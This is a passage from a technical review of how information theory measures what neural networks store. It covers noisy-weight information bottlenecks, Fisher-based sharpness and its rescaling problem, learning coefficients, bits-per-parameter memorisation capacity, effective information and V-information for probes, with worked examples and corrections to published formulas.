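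For random labels, this predicts the exact value of β at which memorisation should stop. With ten classes, memorising one label lowers the loss by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats and adds 2.30 nats of information to the weights, which adds a penalty of 2.30·β. Memorising therefore lowers the sum of loss and penalty if β is below 1 and raises it if β is above 1, whatever the size of the dataset or the network.

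They tested this by giving CIFAR-10 pictures random labels and training a small version of AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier. At various dataset sizes, the network switched abruptly from memorising nearly everything to memorising nothing close to β = 1. Two other architectures, trained on 10,000 pictures, switched at similar values of β.

The switch came slightly before β = 1, perhaps because the computable bound overstates the information needed to fit a label. In a separate measurement at β = 0.1, fitting completely random labels added about 3 nats per picture. At that rate, the break-even point would be β ≈ 0.77.

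With the real labels, the network fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. The weights have to store a regularity only once, even if it holds for thousands of pictures, so the information needed to store it does not grow with the dataset the way the information needed to memorise labels does.

Achille and Soatto also compared two ways of varying a network's complexity. Adding filters, and therefore weights, did not increase test error. Varying β produced the textbook U-shaped curve, with underfitting at one end and overfitting at the other. This is good evidence that information measures complexity better than the number of weights does. But these networks were trained with noise in their weights and an explicit penalty, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what ordinary training stores.

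### Fisher information in ordinary training

Achille and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent limits the information even without a penalty. Its steps are noisy, and noise drives the weights out of sharp minima more easily than out of flat ones. In their account, training behaves as if it minimised

L(w) + (T/2)·log det F(w),

where T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The law they start from assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, which real gradient noise does not have, and they rely on later extensions of it.

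They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and measured the trace of F. After 30 epochs, the trace was much lower with small batches than with large ones, as the argument predicts. They also trained on only the first few classes, and the trace was lower with fewer classes. They take this as a sign that the trace reflects the content of the task, but this result is harder to interpret because a set with fewer classes also has fewer images. The trace is also a cruder measure than the log-determinant in the code length, since a few very sharp directions can dominate it.

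They compared the Fisher and Shannon measures directly on a model with a single parameter. Each dataset consisted of 100 numbers scattered around an unknown mean, which the model had to estimate. To imitate the redundancy of a deep network, they let several values of the parameter give the same estimate but with different sharpness. Smaller batches reduced both measures. The Gaussian code gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, even with the best Gaussian P, while Shannon's measure gave about 4 nats.

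Sending a 32-bit number directly takes only 22 nats, so we can learn almost nothing from the Gaussian figure about how much information the parameter had gained from the data. Achille and colleagues accept that the bound is extremely loose, but they still expect the two measures to rise and fall together, because I(w;D) depends on the curvature and on how far the final weights move when the dataset changes. In one test, they replaced a single training example for a digit classifier, and its final weights moved only a short distance relative to the noise the classifier tolerates.

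### Sharpness depends on the coordinates

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, show that sharp minima can generalise well under most definitions of sharpness. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights going into a layer by a positive number α and dividing all the weights coming out of it by α leaves every output the same but changes the Hessian. A suitable α makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Under these definitions, the argument that sharp minima tend to generalise badly because they need long descriptions, which weaken the guarantee on new data, therefore fails as it stands.

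The effect appears in the small network if its output classifier has its own weight v, so that the logit is v·w₁·s. The settings v = 1, w₁ = 2.94 and v = 10, w₁ = 0.294 give identical answers and probabilities, but the largest curvature, 47.5·(v² + w₁²), is 459 in the first case and 4,754 in the second.

Measuring the volume of the low-loss region does not help either. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network this volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights, because the rescaled copies of the minimum form an endless connected region.

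One reply is that Achille and Soatto claim only that flat minima have low information. A sharp minimum may still have a short description under a different code. Another is that KL divergence does not depend on the coordinates, as Dinh and colleagues acknowledge. The problem comes from rescaling the weights while keeping the same Gaussian P.

The code that Achille and Soatto used in their experiments avoids this problem. Its noise is a percentage of each weight, and its P is flat on a logarithmic scale. Rescaling a layer does not change the percentage error that its weights tolerate, so the description length stays the same. The drawback, as in Information Dropout, is that the length includes an arbitrary constant.

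*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures the curvature H relative to the Fisher matrix F, as tr(F⁻¹H). Any smooth change of coordinates that preserves the network's function changes F and H in the same way, so this measure stays constant. The paper reports that it tracked test performance better than ordinary sharpness in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

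The measure has drawbacks as a substitute for information, though. It requires F to be invertible, which it isn't if any weight has no effect, as with the colour weight. Where H equals F, the measure just counts weights, so for the shape weight it is 47.5/47.5 = 1, however noisy the labels are. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues also use only the diagonal of F, which makes the measure approximately invariant at best.

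Experiments with dataset size raise a different problem. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of a dataset. They estimated the volume around each network's weights by measuring how far the weights could move in 500 random directions before the loss on a small part of the data exceeded a threshold. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on more data generalised better but had smaller volumes. Training on extra examples with wrong labels also reduced the volume, but those networks generalised worse.

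Weights can need a precise description because they encode a useful regularity or because they encode noise, and we can't tell which from the description's length alone. The PAC-Bayes bound partly accounts for this because it divides the description length by the number of examples. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) similarly argues that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. Its experiments showed increased sharpness in networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method intended to find flat minima.

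### When the curvature is zero

The Gaussian formula treats the low-loss region as an ellipsoid, which is often badly wrong. In the network with the extra weight v, the settings with v·w₁ = 2.94 form a curve, and the Hessian has zero curvature along it. The formula therefore allows noise with a standard deviation of 10 in that direction. But a straight line in that direction soon leaves the curve, and noise that large would reverse the network's answers. Large networks have very many such directions.

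Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with models of this kind. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses it to extend the description-length argument. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. A code can assign shorter codewords to larger regions, so specifying weights to within this loss tolerance takes a description of length about −log V(ε), plus a constant. If the region is an ellipsoid in d dimensions, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2). In general, it shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient and can be much smaller than d/2.

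With n examples, specifying the weights more finely than ε ≈ 1/n is pointless because the data are too few to distinguish smaller differences. The length of the description is then about λ log n, which is shorter than the (d/2) log n given by the classical formula, which assumes that F is invertible. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code with length about λ log n exists if the model can represent the true distribution.

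The shape-and-colour network has d = 2, but only one of its weights matters, so λ = ½. For 1,000 examples, the new formula gives ½ ln 1,000 ≈ 3.5 nats, close to the 3.8 from the weight-by-weight calculation. The classical formula gives 6.9 nats.

The theory also predicts that one can round a network's weights to about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits each, where ε is the acceptable increase in loss. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by finding the coarsest rounding grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. As training went on, the estimated λ rose and the models needed finer grids. The relationship was close to linear over a large range of training checkpoints (R² = 0.98).

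That is encouraging, because the Gaussian code gave no result as usable even for one parameter. But the fit leaves out some of the checkpoints, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. It is estimated by varying the weights near their trained values and recording how much the loss rises, and the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings.

### Bits per parameter

A different approach measures the most information a network can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no regularities to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the dataset using the trained model's probabilities. The amount memorised is the dataset's full length in bits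 minus this encoded length.

As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took this maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

This figure counts the bits saved in encoding the training data, not the length of the weights themselves. If knowing the weights shortens the code for a random dataset by n bits on average, then I(w;D) is at least n bits. It may be larger, because the weights can contain information that the model's probabilities don't reveal. The measured capacity is also a lower bound on how much the model can store, since better training might store more. By contrast, the Gaussian description length tends to overestimate the information in the weights.

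Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no information. Capacity also varied somewhat with depth and width, from 2.9 to 4.2 bits in individual models.

Other estimates are quite different. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that memorised random labels, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. They counted the information in each example's label given its input, while Morris and colleagues counted the information in every token of a sequence. The architectures and training procedures also differed. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the model, the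 training procedure and the type of data, so 3.6 is not a universal constant.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from general knowledge of the language by comparing the model with a reference model trained on far more data. They count as memorised only the extra bits that the model saves over the reference when compressing the text, so a sentence that both predict equally well adds nothing. By this measure, memorisation rose with model size and eventually fell as the training set grew.

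At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one such model did, that is 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have stored more than a tiny part of the text word for word. Because this is an average, the model could still have stored particular passages, especially ones that occur many times. The weights can also hold information about a text even if the model cannot reproduce it. For some of the models, an observer could tell with high accuracy which texts were in the training set (an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), although none of those texts could be extracted.

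Morris and colleagues suggest that a model starts to generalise when its capacity is full, because it can then save space only by finding patterns that many examples share. Song and Ye found that spare capacity does not always lead to memorisation. They trained transformers on modular division, which a model can do by memorising a table of answers or by learning the rule. Some transformers learned the rule straight away, even though their estimated capacities were well above the size of the table.

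Song and Ye attribute this to speed. Memorising a random dataset that takes up a fraction f of a model's capacity took about 12·e^(11.1f) epochs, which is 37 epochs for a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for half. In a small model, learning the rule can be faster than memorising the table. Larger models memorised the table first and learned the rule later, and this began at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

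## How information in the weights limits information in the activations

Small batches, noise and explicit penalties can all limit the information that the weights hold about the training data. But a trained network is used on new inputs, where its activations should keep the information relevant to the answer and ignore nuisances such as the background of a photograph. The cross-entropy loss does not require this, and a penalty on I(z;x), the mutual information between the activations z and the input x, applies only to the training inputs.

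Achille and Soatto argued that limiting the information in the weights indirectly limits the information in the activations. The same weights multiply every input, past or future, so imprecise weights make every activation imprecise.

### A bound for one noisy layer

Their argument starts with a linear layer, z = Wx, in which each weight is multiplied by its own random factor with mean 1 and variance v. For a given input, the noise in one activation has variance v·Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². If the components of x are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the noiseless activation varies across inputs with variance Σ wᵢ²E[xᵢ²], where E is the average over inputs. The two sums are about equal when x has many components, so the ratio of signal to noise is about 1/v, whatever the weights are. If z is also roughly Gaussian, each activation carries

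½ log(1 + 1/v)

of information about the input. That is 3.3 bits when the noise is 10% of each weight (v = 0.01), and half a bit when it is 100% (v = 1).

For a whole layer, the sum of these terms equals I(z;x) plus the total correlation of z, which is zero when the activations are independent. In Achille and Soatto's code for the weights, more noise also shortens the description. A shorter description therefore goes with activations that carry less information about the input and are more nearly independent.

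The published theorem says that the bound increases with the noise, when it actually decreases, and omits a factor of 2 in converting information to noise. Neither error changes the conclusion. More seriously, the theorem also gives a lower bound that fails if the inputs are not centred on zero. Inputs that vary only slightly around a large mean meet the stated conditions, but the noise swamps their variation and z carries almost no information about them.

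The result also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which is more reasonable when an activation adds up many inputs. In the shape-and-colour network, each activation depends on a single input. The random factors in the theorem are always positive, so they never change the sign of z₂, and colour stays readable however large they are.

The data processing inequality extends the bound to several layers, because the last layer cannot carry more information than the most restrictive layer lets through. But the extended bound allows an extra nat per activation, so it never falls below 1,000 nats for a network whose narrowest layer has 1,000 activations, while identifying one of ten classes takes only about 2.3 nats. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the extended bound need not be tight.

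They tested the prediction on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares in random positions. The squares were the nuisance n. To estimate I(z;n), they trained a second network to distinguish activations paired with the correct pattern of squares from activations paired with a random one. As the penalty on the weights rose, the estimate fell, while information about the digit stayed roughly constant. In another experiment, they trained a generator to rebuild portraits from the activations. With a stronger penalty, the rebuilt portraits kept the original expression and hair colour but had different backgrounds.

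These results support the theory for networks with noisy weights. The weights of an ordinary trained network are fixed, and its activations may still determine the input exactly.

### Effective information

Achille and colleagues extended the argument to fixed weights by imagining the noise instead of adding it. Let n be Gaussian noise with covariance Σ = βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information of the weights. This is the noise that the task tolerates at level β if the code for the weights, P, is flat. The perturbed network computes activations z_n = f_{w+n}(x), and the effective information in the original activations is

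I_eff(x;z) = I(x;z_n).

The idea is that the network cannot depend on a detail of the input if perturbations that barely affect its answers erase that detail. Connecting this idea to the weights takes four steps.

1. For small noise, z_n ≈ f_w(x) + J·n. The matrix J contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each weight.
2. A linear function of Gaussian noise is Gaussian. Given x, z_n therefore has mean f_w(x) and covariance C = JΣJᵗ.
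3. The Fisher information of z_n about x measures how sharply this distribution changes when the input changes. If C varies slowly with x, it is F_{z|x} = GᵗC⁻¹G, where G contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the input.
4. If z_n determines x closely, the remaining uncertainty is roughly Gaussian with covariance F_{z|x}⁻¹. Subtracting its entropy from that of the input gives

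I_eff(x;z) ≈ H(x) − average of ½ log((2πe)ᵐ / det F_{z|x}),

where m is the number of components of x. The approximation comes from work by Brunel and Nadal (1998) on how populations of neurons encode a stimulus.

A smaller F allows more noise in the weights, which puts more noise in the activations and leaves them with less information about the input. If the noisy activations are still sufficient for the task, they also carry little information about nuisances, because of the link between minimality and invariance.

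### Checking the covariance

Step 3 requires the inverse of C. With Σ = βF⁻¹, this is

C⁻¹ = (1/β)·(JF⁻¹Jᵗ)⁻¹.

Achille and colleagues instead print (1/β)·JFJᵗ for C⁻¹, and *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) repeats it. This expression is correct if J is a rotation, for example, but not in general. For a single activation z = w·x, J is just x. Doubling x quadruples the variance of the noise in z, so C⁻¹ should fall to a quarter of its value, but the printed expression makes it four times larger.

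The two formulas can also differ in which weights matter most. Suppose an activation depends equally on two weights, F is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and β = 1. The noise variances are 0.01 and 1, which add up to 1.01, so C⁻¹ is about 0.99. The printed expression gives 101. The noisier weight actually limits the information, but the printed expression depends mostly on the more sensitive weight.

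The main conclusion still holds in a narrower form. If J and G stay the same and F shrinks by some factor, F_{z|x} shrinks by the same factor. More generally, if F does not increase in any direction in weight space, F_{z|x} cannot increase in any direction.

The effective information in an activation can rise even when the trace and determinant of F both fall. If the diagonal entries of F change from 10 and 1 to 1 and 2, the trace falls from 11 to 3 and the determinant from 10 to 2, but an activation that depends only on the second weight now has half the noise variance, and so more effective information. The finding that small batches reduce the trace of F is therefore only weak evidence that they reduce effective information.

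### Effective information about shape and colour

The shape-and-colour network has discrete inputs, so the derivatives in steps 3 and 4 do not exist, but one can calculate the effective information directly. In the earlier calculation, the shape weight w₁ was 2.94 and tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.145, while the colour weight w₂ was 1 and tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 10, the same as that of P.

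The perturbed shape activation is (2.94 + n₁)·s. Only noise of about 20 standard deviations could reverse its sign, so it keeps almost exactly 1 bit of information about shape. The perturbed colour activation is (1 + n₂)·c, a signal of ±1 in noise with standard deviation 10. The signal-to-noise power ratio is 0.01, which leaves about ½ log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.007 bits of information about colour.

| | Shape | Colour |
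|---|---|---|
| Information in the activations | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effective information, P with standard deviation 10 | almost 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| Effective information, flat P | almost 1 bit | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the unperturbed network | 100% | 100% |

The last row is compatible with the others because a probe is trained on one network. Even if the noise changed w₂ from 1 to −7, a probe trained on the perturbed network would recover colour perfectly from the sign of z₂. Only a decoder that is not given the noise, and so has to work for all the perturbed networks at once, fails to recover colour.

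The value for colour also depends on the scale of P. If w₂ had started at 30, the same noise would leave more than 0.98 bits of information about colour, even though the network would ignore colour just as completely. A flat P avoids this problem but gives the noise in w₂ infinite variance.

### Where the approximations fail

The derivation assumes that β is small, so that the noise is small and step 1 is accurate. But in directions where the loss is flat, the noise is as wide as P no matter how small β is. This doesn't affect accuracy in the small network, because its activations are exactly linear in the weights. In a deep network, the linear approximation is least reliable in the same directions where the noise is supposed to remove nuisances.

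Step 4 fails when little information remains. Let x be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the activation be x plus independent Gaussian noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Exact information | Brunel–Nadal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.007 bits | −3.32 bits |

If a layer has fewer activations than the input has components, as is normal in the later layers of an image classifier, the determinant of F_{z|x} is zero and the approximation gives minus infinity. The same happens if a layer ignores even one direction of variation in the input, so the formula fails for the invariant representations it was meant to explain.

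The qualitative result can sometimes be shown without this formula. If the noise in the activations is Gaussian with the same covariance for every input, increasing it is equivalent to adding more independent noise. The data processing inequality implies that this cannot increase the information in the activations.

The bound also holds in only one direction. Terzi and colleagues point out that effective information can fall because the activations become less sensitive to the input (a smaller G), even if the information in the weights does not fall. An extreme case is a network that memorises 1,000 random binary labels with a single hidden activation that can be only 0 or 1. That activation carries at most 1 bit about any input, while the weights must hold about 1,000 bits about the training set.

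### Surviving noise and affecting the answer

Achille and colleagues treat information that survives the perturbation as the information the network uses. The two can differ in both directions.

Suppose the small network has a skip connection that copies the colour directly into a third activation, z₃ = c, and the output classifier ignores z₃. No weight affects z₃, so noise in the weights cannot disturb it. Its effective information about colour is therefore 1 bit at any β, even though reversing z₃ would never change the network's answer. This is a practical concern because residual networks and transformers both have skip connections.

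The opposite case occurs in the version of the network with an extra output weight v, where the logit is v·w₁·s. At v = 1 and w₁ = 2.94, most of the noise that the Gaussian code allows along the flat direction falls on w₁. The hidden activation w₁·s then keeps only about 0.07 bits of effective information about shape, and none if P is flat, even though the answer depends entirely on shape.

The problem arises partly because the Gaussian code allows too much noise here. The definition is also weak because it measures the information that remains in the perturbed activations without accounting for the matching change in the output classifier.

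### A bound that needs both kinds of information

If low information in the activations guaranteed good performance on new data, the information in the weights would matter only as a means to that end. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured such a guarantee. With n training examples, the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) would, with probability at least 1 − δ, be at most

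√[(2^I(x;z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample to the conjecture in 2020. The conjecture treats the encoder (the part of the network that computes z) as independent of the training data, but training normally fits the encoder to that data.

The conjecture fails for the network that memorises 1,000 random binary labels. Suppose its encoder outputs the stored label for a training input and 0 for any other input. Since z is a single bit, I(x;z) is at most 1 bit, and with δ = 5% the conjecture limits the gap between training and test error to about 5 percentage points. The true gap is about 50 points, because the network makes no errors on the training set and is wrong on about half of new inputs.

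Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that avoids the counterexample. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most

√[(I(x;z|y) + I(encoder;D)) / n].

The first term is the surplus information that Fischer's conditional bottleneck penalises, and the second is the information in the encoder's weights about the training set. For the memorising encoder, the second term is about 1,000 bits, one bit per example, so the bound no longer guarantees a small gap. If the encoder was trained on separate data, the second term is zero.

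The bound holds for every layer, so one can choose the layer that makes it smallest. At a later layer, z contains less information about the input, but the encoder has more weights, which tends to raise the second term. The PAC-Bayes bound, by contrast, includes the information in all the weights.

The proof assumes finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. To cover continuous activations, Kawaguchi and colleagues round them and add to the bound twice the largest change in loss that the rounding can cause. Coarser rounding lowers the measured information but can increase this added term, so coarser rounding alone cannot make the bound arbitrarily small.

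They compared these quantities with the generalisation gap in 540 residual networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with different architectures, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay.

| Estimated quantity | Rank correlation with the gap | Linear correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the activations, averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Information in the activations, smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.72 |
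| Information in all the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the two terms in the bound, smallest over layers | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The sum does best on both measures, but its rank correlation is barely higher than that of the activations alone. The estimates also depend on noise added to the activations for the measurement and on a Gaussian model of the weights. In a smaller experiment that held the estimated I(x;z) roughly constant, the best combined measure had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gap, compared with 0.38 for the activations alone.

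### Tests on larger networks

The most extensive later work replaces bits with sensitivity, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) links sensitivity to flatness through the first layer. That layer computes Wx, so a small change in W has the same kind of effect on later layers as a small change in x. If the output changes little when W changes slightly, it should therefore also change little when x does.

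Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) extended the argument to all layers in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*. They proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly under squared error, sensitivity is at most the square root of the sharpness times a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs. That factor can matter more than the sharpness. For example, a single unit with output w·x has sensitivity |w|, but its sharpness is the average of x², which doesn't depend on w.

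In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered both sharpness and sensitivity. Chen and colleagues also examined 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models. Models with lower sharpness tended to be less sensitive, although a few model families did not fit the pattern. The correlation appeared only after the researchers adjusted both measures for scale.

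Most of these results concern the network's output. For the last hidden layer, the bound divides by the smallest singular value of the output classifier's matrix, which is zero when the layer has more activations than there are classes. With 512 activations and ten classes, for example, flatness places no limit on the information in directions that don't affect the classifier's output.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the number of dimensions that activations occupy in several kinds of image network. Fewer dimensions don't necessarily mean less decodable information, though.

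Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained networks on datasets with two features that both predicted the label, one easier to learn than the other. They measured how well linear probes could recover each feature. On a set of celebrity portraits, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduced the probe's error on the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1%. On three other datasets, the average error on the harder feature fell by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. The result shows that a method designed to find flat minima can make information easier to decode. It does not contradict the theorem, because both features helped to predict the training labels and so neither was a true nuisance.

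Terzi and colleagues provide the closest test of effective information. They studied adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. When they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with stronger alterations, its weights tolerated more noise, a sign that they contained less information. The researchers' theory predicts that the activations also contain less effective information. Yet the researchers could reconstruct recognisable pictures from the activations of adversarially trained networks.

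They also visualised the information that remains despite the noise. For each picture, they computed the activations of a perturbed network, then searched for an input that produced the same activations in the unperturbed network. They call this input an "effective image".

The activations of adversarially trained networks were also useful for unrelated tasks. Terzi and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and retrained little more than the output layer. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 70.6% after adversarial training and 55.6% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher after ordinary training, at 80.2% against 74.5%. A new classifier could therefore still decode details that the original task did not need, even when the weights contained less information. Terzi and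 colleagues did not measure effective information in bits, so their results do not show how much of that detail would have survived the noise.

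## Information that depends on who is decoding it

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the private key can easily decrypt it. An attacker with unlimited time could work out the private key from the public one, so the ciphertext (the encrypted message) and the public key together determine the message. Given the public key, the ciphertext therefore has as much mutual information with the message as a plain copy would. But if the key is long enough, no feasible decoder can read the message without the private key. Mutual information likewise overstates what is available in activations, because it includes everything an unlimited decoder could recover.

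### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the decoder's limits into the definition. They start with a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder f looks at the representation z and gives a probability to every possible value of the target y. It can also make a prediction without seeing z, written f[∅]. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss within the family's reach:

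H_V(y|z) = lowest average of −log f[z](y), over all f in V,

H_V(y) = lowest average of −log f[∅](y), over all f in V.

V-information, or usable information, is the drop in loss from seeing z:

I_V(z→y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|z).

Xu and colleagues require that the family always has the option of ignoring z. Seeing z therefore cannot make the best decoder's predictions worse on average, so V-information is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single example can be negative if the decoder would have predicted that example better without the input.

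If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. A decoder's average log loss is H(y|z) plus a KL term, which is zero for the decoder that outputs p(y|z). V includes this decoder, so the lowest achievable loss is H(y|z). Similarly, H_V(y) equals H(y), so V-information is H(y) − H(y|z), which is I(z;y).

When the family of decoders is limited, computation can increase V-information, whereas the data processing inequality prevents it from increasing mutual information. For example, a reader who can classify text but cannot break codes gets almost no usable information about a message's topic from the ciphertext, but plenty from the decrypted text. V-information is also asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the result is believed to be hard, so decoders with limited time can get far more information about the product from the primes than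 about the primes from the product.

Some familiar statistics are special cases of V-information. If y is a number and each decoder predicts a Gaussian with variance ½ whose mean is a linear function of z, then V-information in nats is R² times the variance of y. The R² values that Balcells and colleagues reported for linear probes of belief states are therefore rescaled V-information.

### Colour as an exclusive-or

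Suppose the shape-and-colour network replaces the colour activation z₂ with two activations, a and b = a·c, where a is a random bit equally likely to be +1 or −1 and c is the colour. Whatever the colour, each activation is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so neither alone carries any information about it. Together they determine the colour, because a·b = c. This is an exclusive-or code, in which the colour is +1 if the two bits match and −1 if they differ.

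A linear decoder computes a logit ℓ = u·a + v·b + k and gives colour +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). Its loss, log(1 + e^(−cℓ)), is convex in cℓ, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average value of cℓ. Since c·a = b and c·b = a, cℓ = u·b + v·a + k·c, which averages zero because a, b and c are each +1 half the time and −1 half the time. The average loss is therefore at least log 2, or 1 bit. A decoder gets the same loss by guessing, so the usable information for linear decoders is 0 bits.

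A small nonlinear decoder does much better. Two ReLU units can compute ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which is 2 if the bits match and 0 if they differ. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by a large constant gives a logit with loss arbitrarily close to zero. If a later layer computed the product a·b, a linear decoder could read the colour there too.

| Decoder family | Usable information in a and b | Usable information in a·b |
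|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two ReLU units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unlimited (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The result also depends on how the decoder is scored. A linear rule that answers +1 only when both bits are +1 is right for three of the four combinations, an accuracy of 75%, even though the usable information is 0 bits. A decoder that applied this rule and then assigned the correct probability to each answer would get 0.31 bits, so calling a decoder family "linear" does not fully specify it.

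### Probes as estimates

A researcher who trains a probe is in effect estimating V-information. The researcher usually freezes the network, runs it on inputs with a known property, trains the probe to predict that property from the activations, and tests the probe on new inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that when the probe is scored by log loss, its architecture defines the family V and its test loss estimates H_V(y|z). The estimate of V-information tends to be too low, because a probe trained on limited data is usually not the best in its family.

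Xu and colleagues prove that for reasonably simple families of predictors, the error in estimating V-information from N examples typically shrinks as 1/√N. Mutual information is much harder to estimate in high dimensions. One popular estimator cannot give a value above about log N for a batch of N examples, however large the true value is.

Much of the debate about probes has been about grammar, such as whether activations reveal that "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probes should estimate mutual information. In that case the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on the mutual information.

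But this view makes probing look pointless. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences share the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, a transformer from 2018, gives every sentence different activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for standard transformer language models. A perfect probe would then give the same result for every such network, trained or untrained, and would only measure how well text predicts grammar.

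Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each context, with fastText, which gives it a single fixed vector. They assumed that a word's BERT vector identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted no more information from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. They attribute these results to limited training data and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

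Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead from the same theorem that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. A unique number assigned to each sentence would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's activations do, but nobody would expect a simple decoder to find the grammar in that number.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the earlier position. Its measure depends on what a learner can predict after seeing a given number of examples, so it describes how soon the learner could find a good decoder. The measure starts at zero, can be negative while the learner overfits, and under standard conditions approaches V-information, which describes the best decoder in a family, as the data grow. With very little data, predictions from BERT's high-dimensional activations were worse than predictions that ignored the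 activations.

### Controls for what the probe contributes

A powerful probe may do well by memorising. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can look up its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this ability by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and training the same kind of probe to predict it. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on this control task the probe's selectivity. For the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, the results were:

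| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Control tasks reveal this difference, which is hard to see from real-task accuracy alone. They can also change comparisons between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 percentage points less accurate than those on the first, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

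Selectivity is harder to interpret as a measure of the representation. A probe can look up a word's random tag only if the activations make the word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone, because its own probe scored 74% on random tags despite other evidence that it had little ability to learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not score lower for it.

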